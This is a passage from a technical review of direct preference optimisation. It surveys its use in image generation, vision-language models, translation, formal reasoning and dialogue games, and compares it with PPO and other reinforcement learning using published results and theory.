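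Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a sequence that starts with SFT, then trains separate specialist models for different domains, many of them with large-scale reinforcement learning, and finally trains a single student to learn from all of them. The student writes its own answers, and a suitable teacher supplies a signal for every token. The sequence does not include DPO. The developers chose this approach mainly because improving one skill in a shared training run often weakens another, and they wanted to preserve each specialist's best performance.

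That worry is understandable given the stage results above. IFEval fell in Olmo 3 while AIME rose, and BBH fell in Apertus while chat improved. Distillation also provides a signal for every token, which carries more information than a single preference between two long answers. But DPO can still help after distillation. Limite 1B had already learned from 26 billion tokens of a teacher's solutions when 18,000 preference pairs raised its average by nearly eight points under the longer limit.

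Large-scale reinforcement learning competes more directly with DPO. Extending the larger Olmo Think model's run from 750 to 2,300 steps added 5.6 points on AIME 2025, more than DPO had, and Ettinger and colleagues stopped for lack of computing power while performance was still improving. A laboratory with enough computing power for such runs has less need for the head start DPO provides. But the comparison between SFT and DPO as starting points ended after 1,000 steps on the smaller model, with the DPO version still ahead, and the Olmo team does not report running it long enough to see whether the lead disappears.

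## Results in images, translation, formal reasoning and agents

DPO needs a log-probability for each of two outputs to the same input. A language model provides these directly, whether it is translating a sentence, solving an equation or playing a game, so the DPO loss works unchanged for these tasks. Image generators don't provide log-probabilities directly, and models that take images as input have a different problem.

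### Image generation

Most text-to-image systems are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture and a network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Many denoising paths can lead to the same picture, so computing its exact probability would require summing over all of them, which is infeasible.

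In 2023 Wallace and colleagues proposed Diffusion-DPO, which defines the implicit reward over the whole denoising path instead of the finished image. This puts an average over paths inside the DPO loss. Moving the average outside gives an upper bound on the loss, which can be estimated from one randomly chosen step at a time. The method also replaces the model's own distribution over paths with the known noising process, so the result is an approximation as well as a bound.

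Each log-probability ratio then becomes a difference between squared errors. Writing $z_t$ for a picture $z$ with noise $\epsilon$ added, and $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the two models' predictions of that noise, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(-\kappa\,[D(z_c) - D(z_r)]\big)\big], \qquad D(z) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_t)\|^2$$

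where $\kappa$ combines beta with the number of steps. $D$ is negative when the trained model predicts the noise better than the reference does, so the loss falls if the model improves on the chosen picture or gets worse on the rejected one.

Newer image generators often use flow matching, in which the model predicts a direction of travel from noise to picture. The path is deterministic, so there are no step-by-step probabilities for DPO to compare. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the process as an equivalent random one. The loss keeps the same form but uses errors in the predicted direction instead of errors in the predicted noise. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a DPO stage of this kind for Alibaba's image model. The developers generated several pictures per prompt from different random seeds, and annotators picked the best and the worst.

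Academic comparisons mostly use Pick-a-Pic v2, a set of about 851,000 human preferences between pictures from early models. The table shows results for two of those models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, taken from Li and colleagues and from *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The scores come from PickScore, a model that predicts human preferences, and are multiplied by 100. SFT here means training the model to reproduce the preferred pictures.

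| Model | Source | Original | SFT | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | Li and colleagues | 21.03 | 21.76 | 21.44 |
| SD 1.5 | Fu and colleagues | 20.88 | 21.68 | 21.31 |
| SDXL | Li and colleagues | 22.88 | 22.19 | 23.25 |
| SDXL | Fu and colleagues | 22.90 | 22.28 | 22.88 |

On the weaker model, plain imitation (SFT) beat DPO. On SDXL, imitation made the pictures worse, probably because many of the preferred pictures came from models weaker than SDXL. DPO can still learn from such pairs because it uses the difference between the two pictures. The SDXL results are not entirely consistent, though. Fu and colleagues found that DPO did not improve PickScore, although another automatic metric, ImageReward, rose from 0.90 to 1.02. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports a very small PickScore gain for SDXL from SFT (22.71 to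 22.77) and a larger one from DPO (to 23.14). PickScore was also trained on Pick-a-Pic data, so it is not a fully independent measure of models trained on those preferences.

Longer training can spoil the generated pictures. Fu and colleagues found that the model's errors rose on both the preferred and rejected pictures in each pair, but faster on the rejected ones, so the margin between them kept growing. Automatic scores rose early and then levelled off or fell, and the samples developed oversaturated colours and odd textures.

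Their remedy limits the push away from the rejected picture. Suppose $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the errors on the chosen and rejected pictures, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the rejected one. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the chosen picture's error by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_c\|^2 - \lambda\, g_c \cdot g_r\big)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, raising the error on the rejected picture also raises it on the chosen one. Keeping $\lambda$ below $\|g_c\|^2 / (g_c \cdot g_r)$ prevents this to first order. Fu and colleagues estimate the limit from gradients at the model's output, which adds almost no computation.

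On SD 1.5, this safeguard raised DPO's ImageReward score from 0.17 to 0.62, but SFT scored 0.66, so much of the gain is DPO catching up with SFT. The result on Ovis-U1, a more recent model with 3.6 billion parameters, is perhaps more informative. Ordinary DPO on 33,000 pairs barely changed its score for following detailed prompts, from 83.72 to 83.78, while DPO with the safeguard raised it to 84.84.

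Li and colleagues blame the sigmoid weight instead. In image training $\kappa$ can be around 2,500, so the weight on a pair drops almost to zero as soon as the model separates the two pictures, before it has refined the details. They replace it with a weight that declines linearly and never quite reaches zero, and let the reference model slowly follow the trained one. This method beat SFT on SD 1.5 (22.13 against 21.76), but was barely ahead of ordinary Diffusion-DPO on SDXL.

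Baidu's ERNIE Team (2026) describes the same instability in *ERNIE-Image Technical Report*. Squared error has no upper limit, so a model can reduce the DPO loss by making its error on rejected images enormous, and the team warns that this often leads to collapse. The team added the ordinary training error on both the preferred and rejected images to the loss, and found that a strong model needed only a few DPO steps.

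The source of the images also matters. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) reports that DPO on pairs generated by the model itself and ranked by a reward model did not improve the model, and made it slightly worse on some measures. The paper attributes this to imperfect samples from a base model that was not already good. In *Flow-GRPO* (2025), by contrast, online DPO did better than offline DPO, though reinforcement learning beat both.

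### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question as input and produces a text answer. Developers can compute the log-probability of that answer exactly, so they can use the DPO loss unchanged, with the picture as part of the prompt. They usually aim to reduce hallucination, meaning descriptions of things that are not in the picture. A preference pair typically contrasts an accurate answer with an inaccurate one.

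In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO teaches a model to use images. They trained Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The model trained without images did about as well on MMHalBench, a hallucination test, and if anything slightly better.

This can happen because the loss does not require the preference to depend on the picture. Any way of telling the chosen answer from the rejected one can lower the loss, and the wording alone may be enough, for example if accurate answers tend to be more cautious.

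Wang and colleagues therefore added pairs with the same answer on both sides but, on the rejected side, a cropped picture missing much of the relevant content. They also added a term that discourages the model from making the chosen answer less likely than it is under the reference model. The table compares their method, mDPO, with ordinary DPO on the same data. MMHalBench scores run from 0 to 6. The next two columns give the percentage of answers containing a hallucination on two other tests, and coverage is the percentage of objects in the picture that the model mentions.

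| Model | MMHalBench | Object HalBench | AMBER | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | 2.11 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| with DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| with mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA 7B | 2.19 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| with DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| with mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

Ordinary DPO had mixed effects, but mDPO cut hallucination in both models. Some of Bunny's improvement may come from less complete answers, because its coverage fell by eight points. LLaVA's improvement looks more genuine because its coverage stayed about level with the original model's. The baselines are the instruction-tuned models without further SFT on the chosen answers, so the table doesn't show how much that SFT alone would have helped.

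Comparing pictures breaks a step in DPO's derivation, because the normalising term $\beta \log Z$ cancels only when both answers belong to the same prompt. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, point out that two pictures, $m$ and $m'$, have different normalising terms, so the correct margin should include an extra $\beta \log \big(Z(m,x)/Z(m',x)\big)$. Losses like mDPO's leave this out, which shifts the target by an unknown amount for every pair, although mDPO's results suggest that the biased loss is still useful.

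Deng and colleagues restore the cancellation by showing the model both pictures at once, with an instruction that specifies which one to answer about, so the pair again consists of two answers to one prompt. They also worry that when the rejected picture is a different photograph or a newly generated scene, models may learn the shortcut of recognising it by its style. So they made about 19,500 contrasting examples by editing one detail at a time, such as an object's colour. Their method had the best overall results on five benchmarks.

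The problem persists in recent work. Wu, Wang and He (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, report that models in multimodal preference training often fail to distinguish a picture from a copy with its critical content removed. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, similarly gave the model a picture with a helpful description, then removed the description and measured how much the DPO margin shrank. For DPO and two of its variants, the change was close to zero for most pairs.

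Ko and colleagues' solution adds two terms to the loss. One rewards a larger margin with the caption than without it. The other keeps the margin positive when the caption is missing, because otherwise the model could increase the difference between the two margins by getting worse without captions. Each margin compares two answers to the same input, so the normalising terms cancel here. On Object HalBench, the method cut the share of answers with hallucinations by 36% in a 2-billion-parameter model, while scores for general reasoning held up.

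### Translation

Machine translation was an early case of developers changing the loss to save memory as well as improve results. In 2024 Haoran Xu and colleagues proposed Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) for ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. For each sentence, they collected translations from a human, GPT-4 and ALMA. Automatic evaluators scored all three, and the best and worst became the preference pair. The human translation often didn't score highest, which is a problem for ordinary SFT because it treats human translations as the ideal.

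CPO drops the reference model and adds an imitation term for the chosen translation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\big]$$

The first part is the DPO loss with a reference model that gives every translation the same probability, so the reference terms cancel. The second part keeps the model from drifting too far from good translations, as the reference model would otherwise do.

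With about 22,000 source sentences, the new model matched or beat GPT-4 and the winners of the annual WMT translation competition on several test sets. It also scored higher than versions trained with plain DPO or with SFT on the preferred translations. However, some of the evaluators used to choose the pairs were also used to grade the final translations, so the scores may partly reflect those evaluators' preferences.

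### Stepwise mathematics

In mathematics, a program can label preference pairs by checking answers. Pang and colleagues did this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). The model wrote many worked solutions to each training problem. Solutions with the right final answer became the chosen responses, and those with the wrong one became the rejected responses. After each round of training, the improved model wrote the solutions for the next round and served as its reference model.

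The label depends only on the final answer, so a solution with faulty steps can still count as correct if the errors cancel out. The loss is the DPO loss plus an imitation term for the chosen solution, with that term divided by the solution's length.

That added term made a large difference on GSM8K. The original model scored 55.6%, SFT on the dataset's own solutions reached 63.5%, and standard DPO reached 61.8%. The new method, which combines DPO with imitation, reached 73.1% after one round and 81.6% after four.

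Later developers have paired the outputs of a strong model and a much weaker one instead of running repeated rounds of DPO. Pairs that favored the strong model's reasoning improved mathematics results in Olmo 3 and Limite 1B, although the developers did not check that each chosen answer was right.

### Formal reasoning with a solver

Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained models to translate problems into formal logic and check the consequences with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of constraints can all be true together. To prove a conclusion, the model writes down the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If Z3 finds them contradictory, the conclusion follows. The model can call Z3 several times and correct its code before answering.

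Ganguly and colleagues had a teacher model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, attempt each training problem several times. They counted an attempt as "gold" if it reached the right answer with executable, relevant and non-trivial solver code. Each preference pair contained the complete records of a gold attempt and one that either failed or reached the right answer with weak formal support. They first ran SFT on the gold attempts, then applied the standard DPO loss only to the tokens the model wrote, excluding the Z3 solver's output.

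They tested Qwen models of three sizes on 7,254 problems, with four attempts at each. The reliability column gives the percentage of problems that a model solved all four times.

| Model | Accuracy per attempt | Reliability | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B original | 85.6 | 64.1 | 18,970 |
| 4B SFT | 96.0 | 89.2 | 13,700 |
| 4B DPO | 97.0 | 91.7 | 12,720 |
| 9B original | 94.8 | 85.8 | 15,690 |
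| 9B SFT | 97.2 | 92.3 | 12,310 |
| 9B DPO | 97.7 | 93.4 | 11,850 |
| 27B original | 99.1 | 97.7 | 9,510 |
| 27B SFT | 98.9 | 97.1 | 7,920 |
| 27B DPO | 99.5 | 98.6 | 6,780 |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement in the smaller models. At 4 billion parameters, the DPO model solved 25 problems at least once that the SFT model never solved, and the SFT model solved 8 that the DPO model never solved. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the net gain of 17 is only about 0.2% of the problems. At 9 billion parameters, the corresponding counts were 13 and 8.

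DPO brought larger gains in reliability and in the quality of the reasoning records. Averaged over the datasets, the share of attempts with both a correct answer and sound solver evidence was 3.6 to 5.0 percentage points higher with DPO than with SFT, depending on model size. SFT had slightly lowered the largest model's reliability, and DPO more than reversed that drop.

Ganguly and colleagues tested whether more SFT would work as well as DPO by replacing DPO with additional SFT on the 4-billion-parameter model, using the same amount of computation. Across 1,000 problems from five hard benchmarks, reliability was 40.9% after the original SFT, 43.9% after DPO and 44.0% after the extra SFT. Accuracy per attempt was higher with DPO, at 60.3% compared with 59.1% for the extra SFT. The reliability gain may therefore come more from extra training than from the contrast between good and bad attempts.

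DPO's advantage in the quality of the records is harder to attribute to extra training, since this comparison covers only the answers. But the relevance and triviality checks that helped select the training data were also used to grade the results. These checks rely on fairly crude text matching and cannot show that the formal version means the same as the original problem.

### Dialogue games

For a multi-turn agent, developers must decide how much of the interaction to put in each preference pair. Nan Li (2026), in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, studied this with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on 14 dialogue games, including word guessing, giving clues and navigation. The overall score is the share of games the model plays without breaking the rules, multiplied by the quality of its play. SFT on successful games raised this score from 13.05 to 43.85.

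In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word from feedback, the model's remaining errors were easy to detect. It repeated rejected guesses or offered words of the wrong length. Li built preference pairs that share a game history and differ in a single reply. The chosen reply came from a successful game, and a program corrupted it to make the rejected one, for instance by inserting the previous guess.

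The first DPO pass used 1,905 of these pairs. A second pass targeted invented words and duplicated answers. A third used 77 pairs from the model's own games, where one reply had led to a better outcome than another at the same point. The table gives the change in score for all 14 games at each pass, first in the sequence that produced the submitted model and then in a separate series run on one machine.

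| DPO pass | Submitted model | Separate series |
|---|---|---|
| First | +2.98 | +1.49 |
| Second | −1.31 | +1.34 |
| Third | +3.00 | −2.07 |

Only the first pass helped in both series. Two unrelated software bugs made it possible to estimate the noise. Each had stopped a training stage from changing the model, so Li had evaluated identical weights three times, with scores from 43.35 to 44.09. The first pass's gains are larger than that range, including a gain of 1.85 when the pass was repeated in the separate series. The later changes also exceed the range, but they reverse direction between the two series, so they don't show whether those passes help.

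Even the successful pass had a narrow effect on behaviour. In a Wordle test, the model stopped repeating guesses but began inventing words and duplicating answers. In the competition's final evaluation, the submitted model scored only 3 to 10 on the hidden Wordle tests. Another team's model, built from the same base with SFT alone, scored 46.01 overall on the public games, compared with 38.92 for Li's. Better demonstrations would probably have helped more than the later DPO passes.

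Li matched whole dialogues from 3,973 successful games with failed ones that began in the same way, and DPO on these pairs reduced the score from about 44 to 12.35. The model began adding conversational remarks before its moves, which broke the rules of several games. Restricting the chosen dialogues to those from stronger models raised the score only to 25.76.

Ganguly and colleagues also compared complete interactions, but their models improved. One likely reason is that a single teacher produced both attempts in each pair, and the chosen attempts had to follow the required format. Li's successful and failed dialogues came from various models, so they could differ in style and other ways unrelated to why one game succeeded. DPO may learn these incidental differences along with the useful ones.

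## Quality compared with reinforcement learning on the same data

Even when DPO improves a model, reinforcement learning might have improved it more with the same preference data. In side-by-side tests, Rafailov and colleagues found in 2023 that DPO matched or outperformed PPO, but two broader comparisons in 2024 found PPO better. Later experiments suggest that whether a model trains on its own fresh answers often matters more than which of the two losses it uses.

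### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive each continuation was. The classifier also labelled the preference pairs, so the team knew the true reward. They ran 22 training runs with different settings and plotted average reward against KL divergence from the reference model. This is fairer than comparing rewards alone, since a method can usually get more reward by letting the model drift further. DPO had the highest reward at every KL value, even compared with PPO runs trained on the classifier's own score instead of a learned reward model's.

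This result probably doesn't reflect a limit of PPO itself, because both methods aim at the same optimum and a PPO run with the true reward has better information than DPO gets from preference pairs. Those PPO runs must have stopped short of the optimum, even though the team had normalised the rewards and done extra tuning for one version.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. At high temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

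People also compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when it was also asked which summary was more concise, and 47% of the time when it wasn't. So DPO's lead over PPO in summarisation was modest.

The dialogue experiment had no working PPO model for comparison. The team trained Pythia-2.8B on 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and tried a public PPO model trained on the same data, but could not find a prompt or temperature at which the PPO model beat the base model. As a substitute, they drew 128 answers from an SFT model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this compute-heavy procedure or better, which is a good result for DPO but only weak evidence about how it compares with PPO.

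### A better-tuned PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why DPO did best on academic benchmarks while the best-known commercial assistants used PPO. They suspected that academic PPO runs were poorly tuned, so they changed PPO training by normalising the advantages, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy.

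The effect was large on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% of the introductory problems after SFT, with five attempts at each. Ordinary PPO cut this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and the moving reference raised it to 44.4%. An iterated form of DPO scored 34.2%, so DPO would have looked clearly better in a comparison with ordinary PPO alone.

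Iterated DPO works in rounds, as in Pang and colleagues' work on mathematics. In each round, a reward model or program tests label the new answers. The table gives the main results. The dialogue and safety tests used Llama 2 7B, and the programming tests used Code Llama 34B. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dialogue dataset, and a separate reward model graded the answers. SafeRLHF contains expert judgements of helpfulness and safety. CodeContests has harder programming problems, and for each one the model wrote 1,000 programs and submitted ten.

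| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers (%) | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory (%) | 38.6 | not tested | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| APPS, competition (%) | 3.9 | not tested | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| CodeContests (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

In dialogue, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better than DPO's in 42% of cases and worse in 30%, with the rest ties. Against iterated DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%. On SafeRLHF, PPO and DPO both made the model safe, but only PPO also made it more helpful.

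DPO's poor programming results come from experiments in which it and PPO learned from different data. The worst was a zero on CodeContests, where the DPO model ended up writing meaningless fragments of code. PPO learned from the model's own attempts, with a reward of 10 when a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise, so it needed no reward model. Plain DPO learned from the correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset.

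Iterated DPO's failure on APPS is stronger evidence because its pairs were labelled using the same tests. However, the model wrote only five programs per problem, and when all five failed, the chosen program came from the dataset, so on hard problems iterated DPO often trained on code the model had not written. PPO also needed a capable starting model. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, it scored 29.4% on introductory problems, slightly below SFT's 30.0%.

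### The mismatch between the model and its data

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to preference pairs that don't resemble what the model writes. They tested this on SafeRLHF, starting from a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. DPO on the SafeRLHF pairs produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the model first on safe answers from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%. Dropping pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and dropping those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the answers less helpful. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own answers reached 99.9%. PPO reached 99.5% from the original Alpaca model without any of these changes.

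They also offer a proof that DPO has bad solutions which PPO can't reach. Suppose there are three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The dataset has one pair, which prefers the first answer to the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained model's probabilities for those two, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

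The loss reaches its minimum when $b$ is zero, whatever $a$ is. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes the DPO loss. PPO can't arrive at this solution, because the KL penalty is infinite for giving any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference model.

The proof requires the third answer to have zero probability under the reference model, but a language model normally gives every answer at least a tiny probability. Once the third answer has some probability, the bad model also maximises PPO's objective for a reward function that scores that answer highly and fits the single pair just as well. In practice, the result therefore depends on which of the many possible solutions training finds. PPO's penalty on the answers it samples helps it avoid the bad solutions. In a toy problem with eight prompts and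 eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers rare.

### Five datasets and one starting model

Ivison and colleagues made the most careful comparison on shared data. They started every run from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 2 13B. For PPO, they trained the reward model on the same pairs as DPO and took the prompts from the same dataset. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback. Chatbot Arena, which consists of votes by visitors to a public website, had only 20,465 pairs.

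They tested the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories and averaged the category scores. The table gives the overall averages, then PPO's lead over DPO in five of the categories. The SFT model averaged 56.8.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
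| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Mean lead | | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by a mean of 0.7 points. Scores in the sixth category, factual knowledge, hardly differed. Ivison and colleagues report that the lead is statistically significant at the 5% level, and a paired test on the five differences in the averages gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is modest evidence. An appendix lists the same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback at 61.7 instead of 62.2, so repeating a run can apparently shift an average by nearly as much as PPO's mean lead.

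The category means average over large differences between datasets. PPO's whole safety advantage comes from Chatbot Arena, whose voters seem to have favoured answers that the safety tests penalise. Training on those votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods were about equally safe. The Nectar dataset accounts for most of PPO's advantage in reasoning and most of its deficit in truthfulness. Coding is the only category in which PPO led on every dataset.

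PPO may lead in reasoning because its models were far more likely than DPO's to work through a mathematics problem step by step, even when the prompt contained no worked example. They also scored 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 on average.

### What a better reward model adds

A separate reward model can be larger than the model being trained, and it can learn from extra data. Ivison and colleagues tried both, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets. They first tested the reward models directly on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly, and best-of-16, which measures the quality of the answer it picks from 16 attempts by the SFT model. Then they used each reward model for PPO on the UltraFeedback prompts.

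| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

All three alternative reward models beat the original when tested directly, but only the 70B model trained on UltraFeedback improved the PPO model's final average. The gain was 0.6 points, mostly from mathematics. Training the smaller reward model on the data mixture raised its RewardBench score by nearly 19 points but made the PPO model slightly worse. A reward model's ranking accuracy therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how well a model trained against it with PPO will perform.

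PPO can also train on prompts for which nobody has collected preferences, while offline DPO can't use such prompts until someone writes and ranks answers to them. PPO with the GSM8K training prompts and a 70B reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46% after SFT to 62%. Adding mathematics and programming prompts did not help for general use, however, probably because UltraFeedback already covered those subjects.

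The team then repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B with the same settings. The average was 61.3 after SFT, 64.1 after DPO, 64.9 after PPO with an 8B reward model, and 65.8 after PPO with a 70B one. One sentence in the paper says that DPO performed better than PPO here, but the paper's own table shows the reverse. PPO's 0.8-point lead with the 8B reward model is close to its earlier lead, but it came from different skills. PPO gained 5.6 points over DPO in following instructions and only 0.3 in coding, where it had been most consistent on Tülu 2. Adding the extra prompts to the best Llama 3 recipe cut the average to 58.9, below SFT, mainly because reasoning scores collapsed.

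### How much the comparison can explain

The choice of data made a much bigger difference than the choice of algorithm. Moving from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback raised DPO's average score by 6.3 points, nine times PPO's mean lead over DPO. DPO trained on UltraFeedback also beat PPO trained on any of the other four datasets by at least 2.3 points. Across the 14 datasets Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO, average scores spanned 9.5 points. A team with mediocre preference pairs would do better to replace them than to switch to PPO, which took about three days, compared with nine hours for DPO.

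The cause of PPO's small lead is harder to identify, because the two methods differed in several ways. PPO used a separate reward model and a different loss, and it trained on answers it had just generated. "Same data" here means only the same labelled pairs. DPO might have closed the gap if it had been trained on fresh answers ranked by the same reward model, but the study did not test that version. The 70B reward model makes the comparison harder still, because it gives PPO a training signal from a much larger network. DPO could use that signal too if the large model ranked new pairs.

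Tuning is less of a concern here than in the earlier studies. Ivison and colleagues searched for good settings for both methods in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, then reused the settings they found. They tuned PPO a bit more, trying four KL penalties and several batch sizes, and used a lower penalty for the runs with larger reward models. The lead is small enough that a somewhat better search for either method could plausibly change its size.

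### When the two methods should differ

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out when theory predicts a gap between DPO and reinforcement learning. They judge a policy by the RLHF objective, computed with the true reward. They first assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so that only the capacity of the networks can cause a gap.

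| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Equal | DPO equal or better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF equal or better | Either can win |

When the reward model is too simple, RLHF loses information in its first stage and then optimises the wrong target. DPO avoids this problem by skipping that stage. When the policy is too limited, RLHF still learns the true reward and finds the best available policy, whereas DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the preferences. If no available policy predicts them perfectly, the best predictor may not be the policy that earns the most reward. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can't always match RLHF in this second case, even with an elaborate way of choosing which answers to compare.

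If both networks can express only the same limited set of rewards, offline DPO and RLHF perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

Which case is realistic? Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder job. A reward model only has to score finished answers. A policy chooses one token at a time, and the best choice satisfies

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{\,q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})/\beta}$$

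where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. For the last token, $q^*$ is simply the reward. For earlier tokens it is a kind of average over all the ways in which the reference model might continue, weighted towards the good ones. A model that trains with DPO has to absorb this quantity from the pairs. In mathematics, that would mean knowing from the first line which approach is likely to work, whereas a reward model can wait for the result.

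*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) makes a related argument about tasks in which judging an answer is simpler than writing one. It proposes that first fitting a simple reward model to judge answers narrows the search, because reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, while DPO searches through all policies.

Limited data can produce a gap even when both networks are large enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers, in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, a reward model that exploits this simplicity can reach a squared error of order $k \log d / n$. DPO's error stays of order $d/n$, because $q^*$ combines the simple reward with the reference model's behaviour and generally depends on all the features. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is about 14 times as large,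 ignoring constants.

This result needs some caution because the reward model's advantage comes from a special estimator that searches for the few relevant features. Ordinary reward-model training does not do this search, and the estimator can be very slow to compute. The paper also analyses a faster estimator, with an error of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. But the lower bound on DPO's error is proved only for datasets of roughly $d^2$ pairs or more, and at that size the guarantee for the faster estimator is no better than DPO's.

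Small experiments with GPT-2-large agree with the theory. RLHF performed better than online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen, but worse when the reward model was weakened. A separate reward model trained on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs also learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, especially when there were few pairs.

Shi and colleagues use their framework to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They argue that PPO beat DPO in Xu and colleagues' experiments, and in Ivison and colleagues' experiments with a large reward model, because the reward signal was good. This fits the programming tests well. They attribute DPO's win in Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment task to a weak reward model, but that does not explain why PPO runs using the true reward also lost to DPO, which points to poor optimisation. The theory also explains little about Ivison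 and colleagues' main comparison, where the policy and the reward model both started from the same 13B network. Since the two had similar capacity, any real lead would have to come from limited data or from the training itself.

### Fresh answers, online DPO and GRPO

Another line of theory concerns which answers the data contain. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, summarise a result by Song and colleagues on the conditions under which each method is sure to find the best policy. If $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset, offline DPO needs a constant $C$ such that

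$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right] \le C$$

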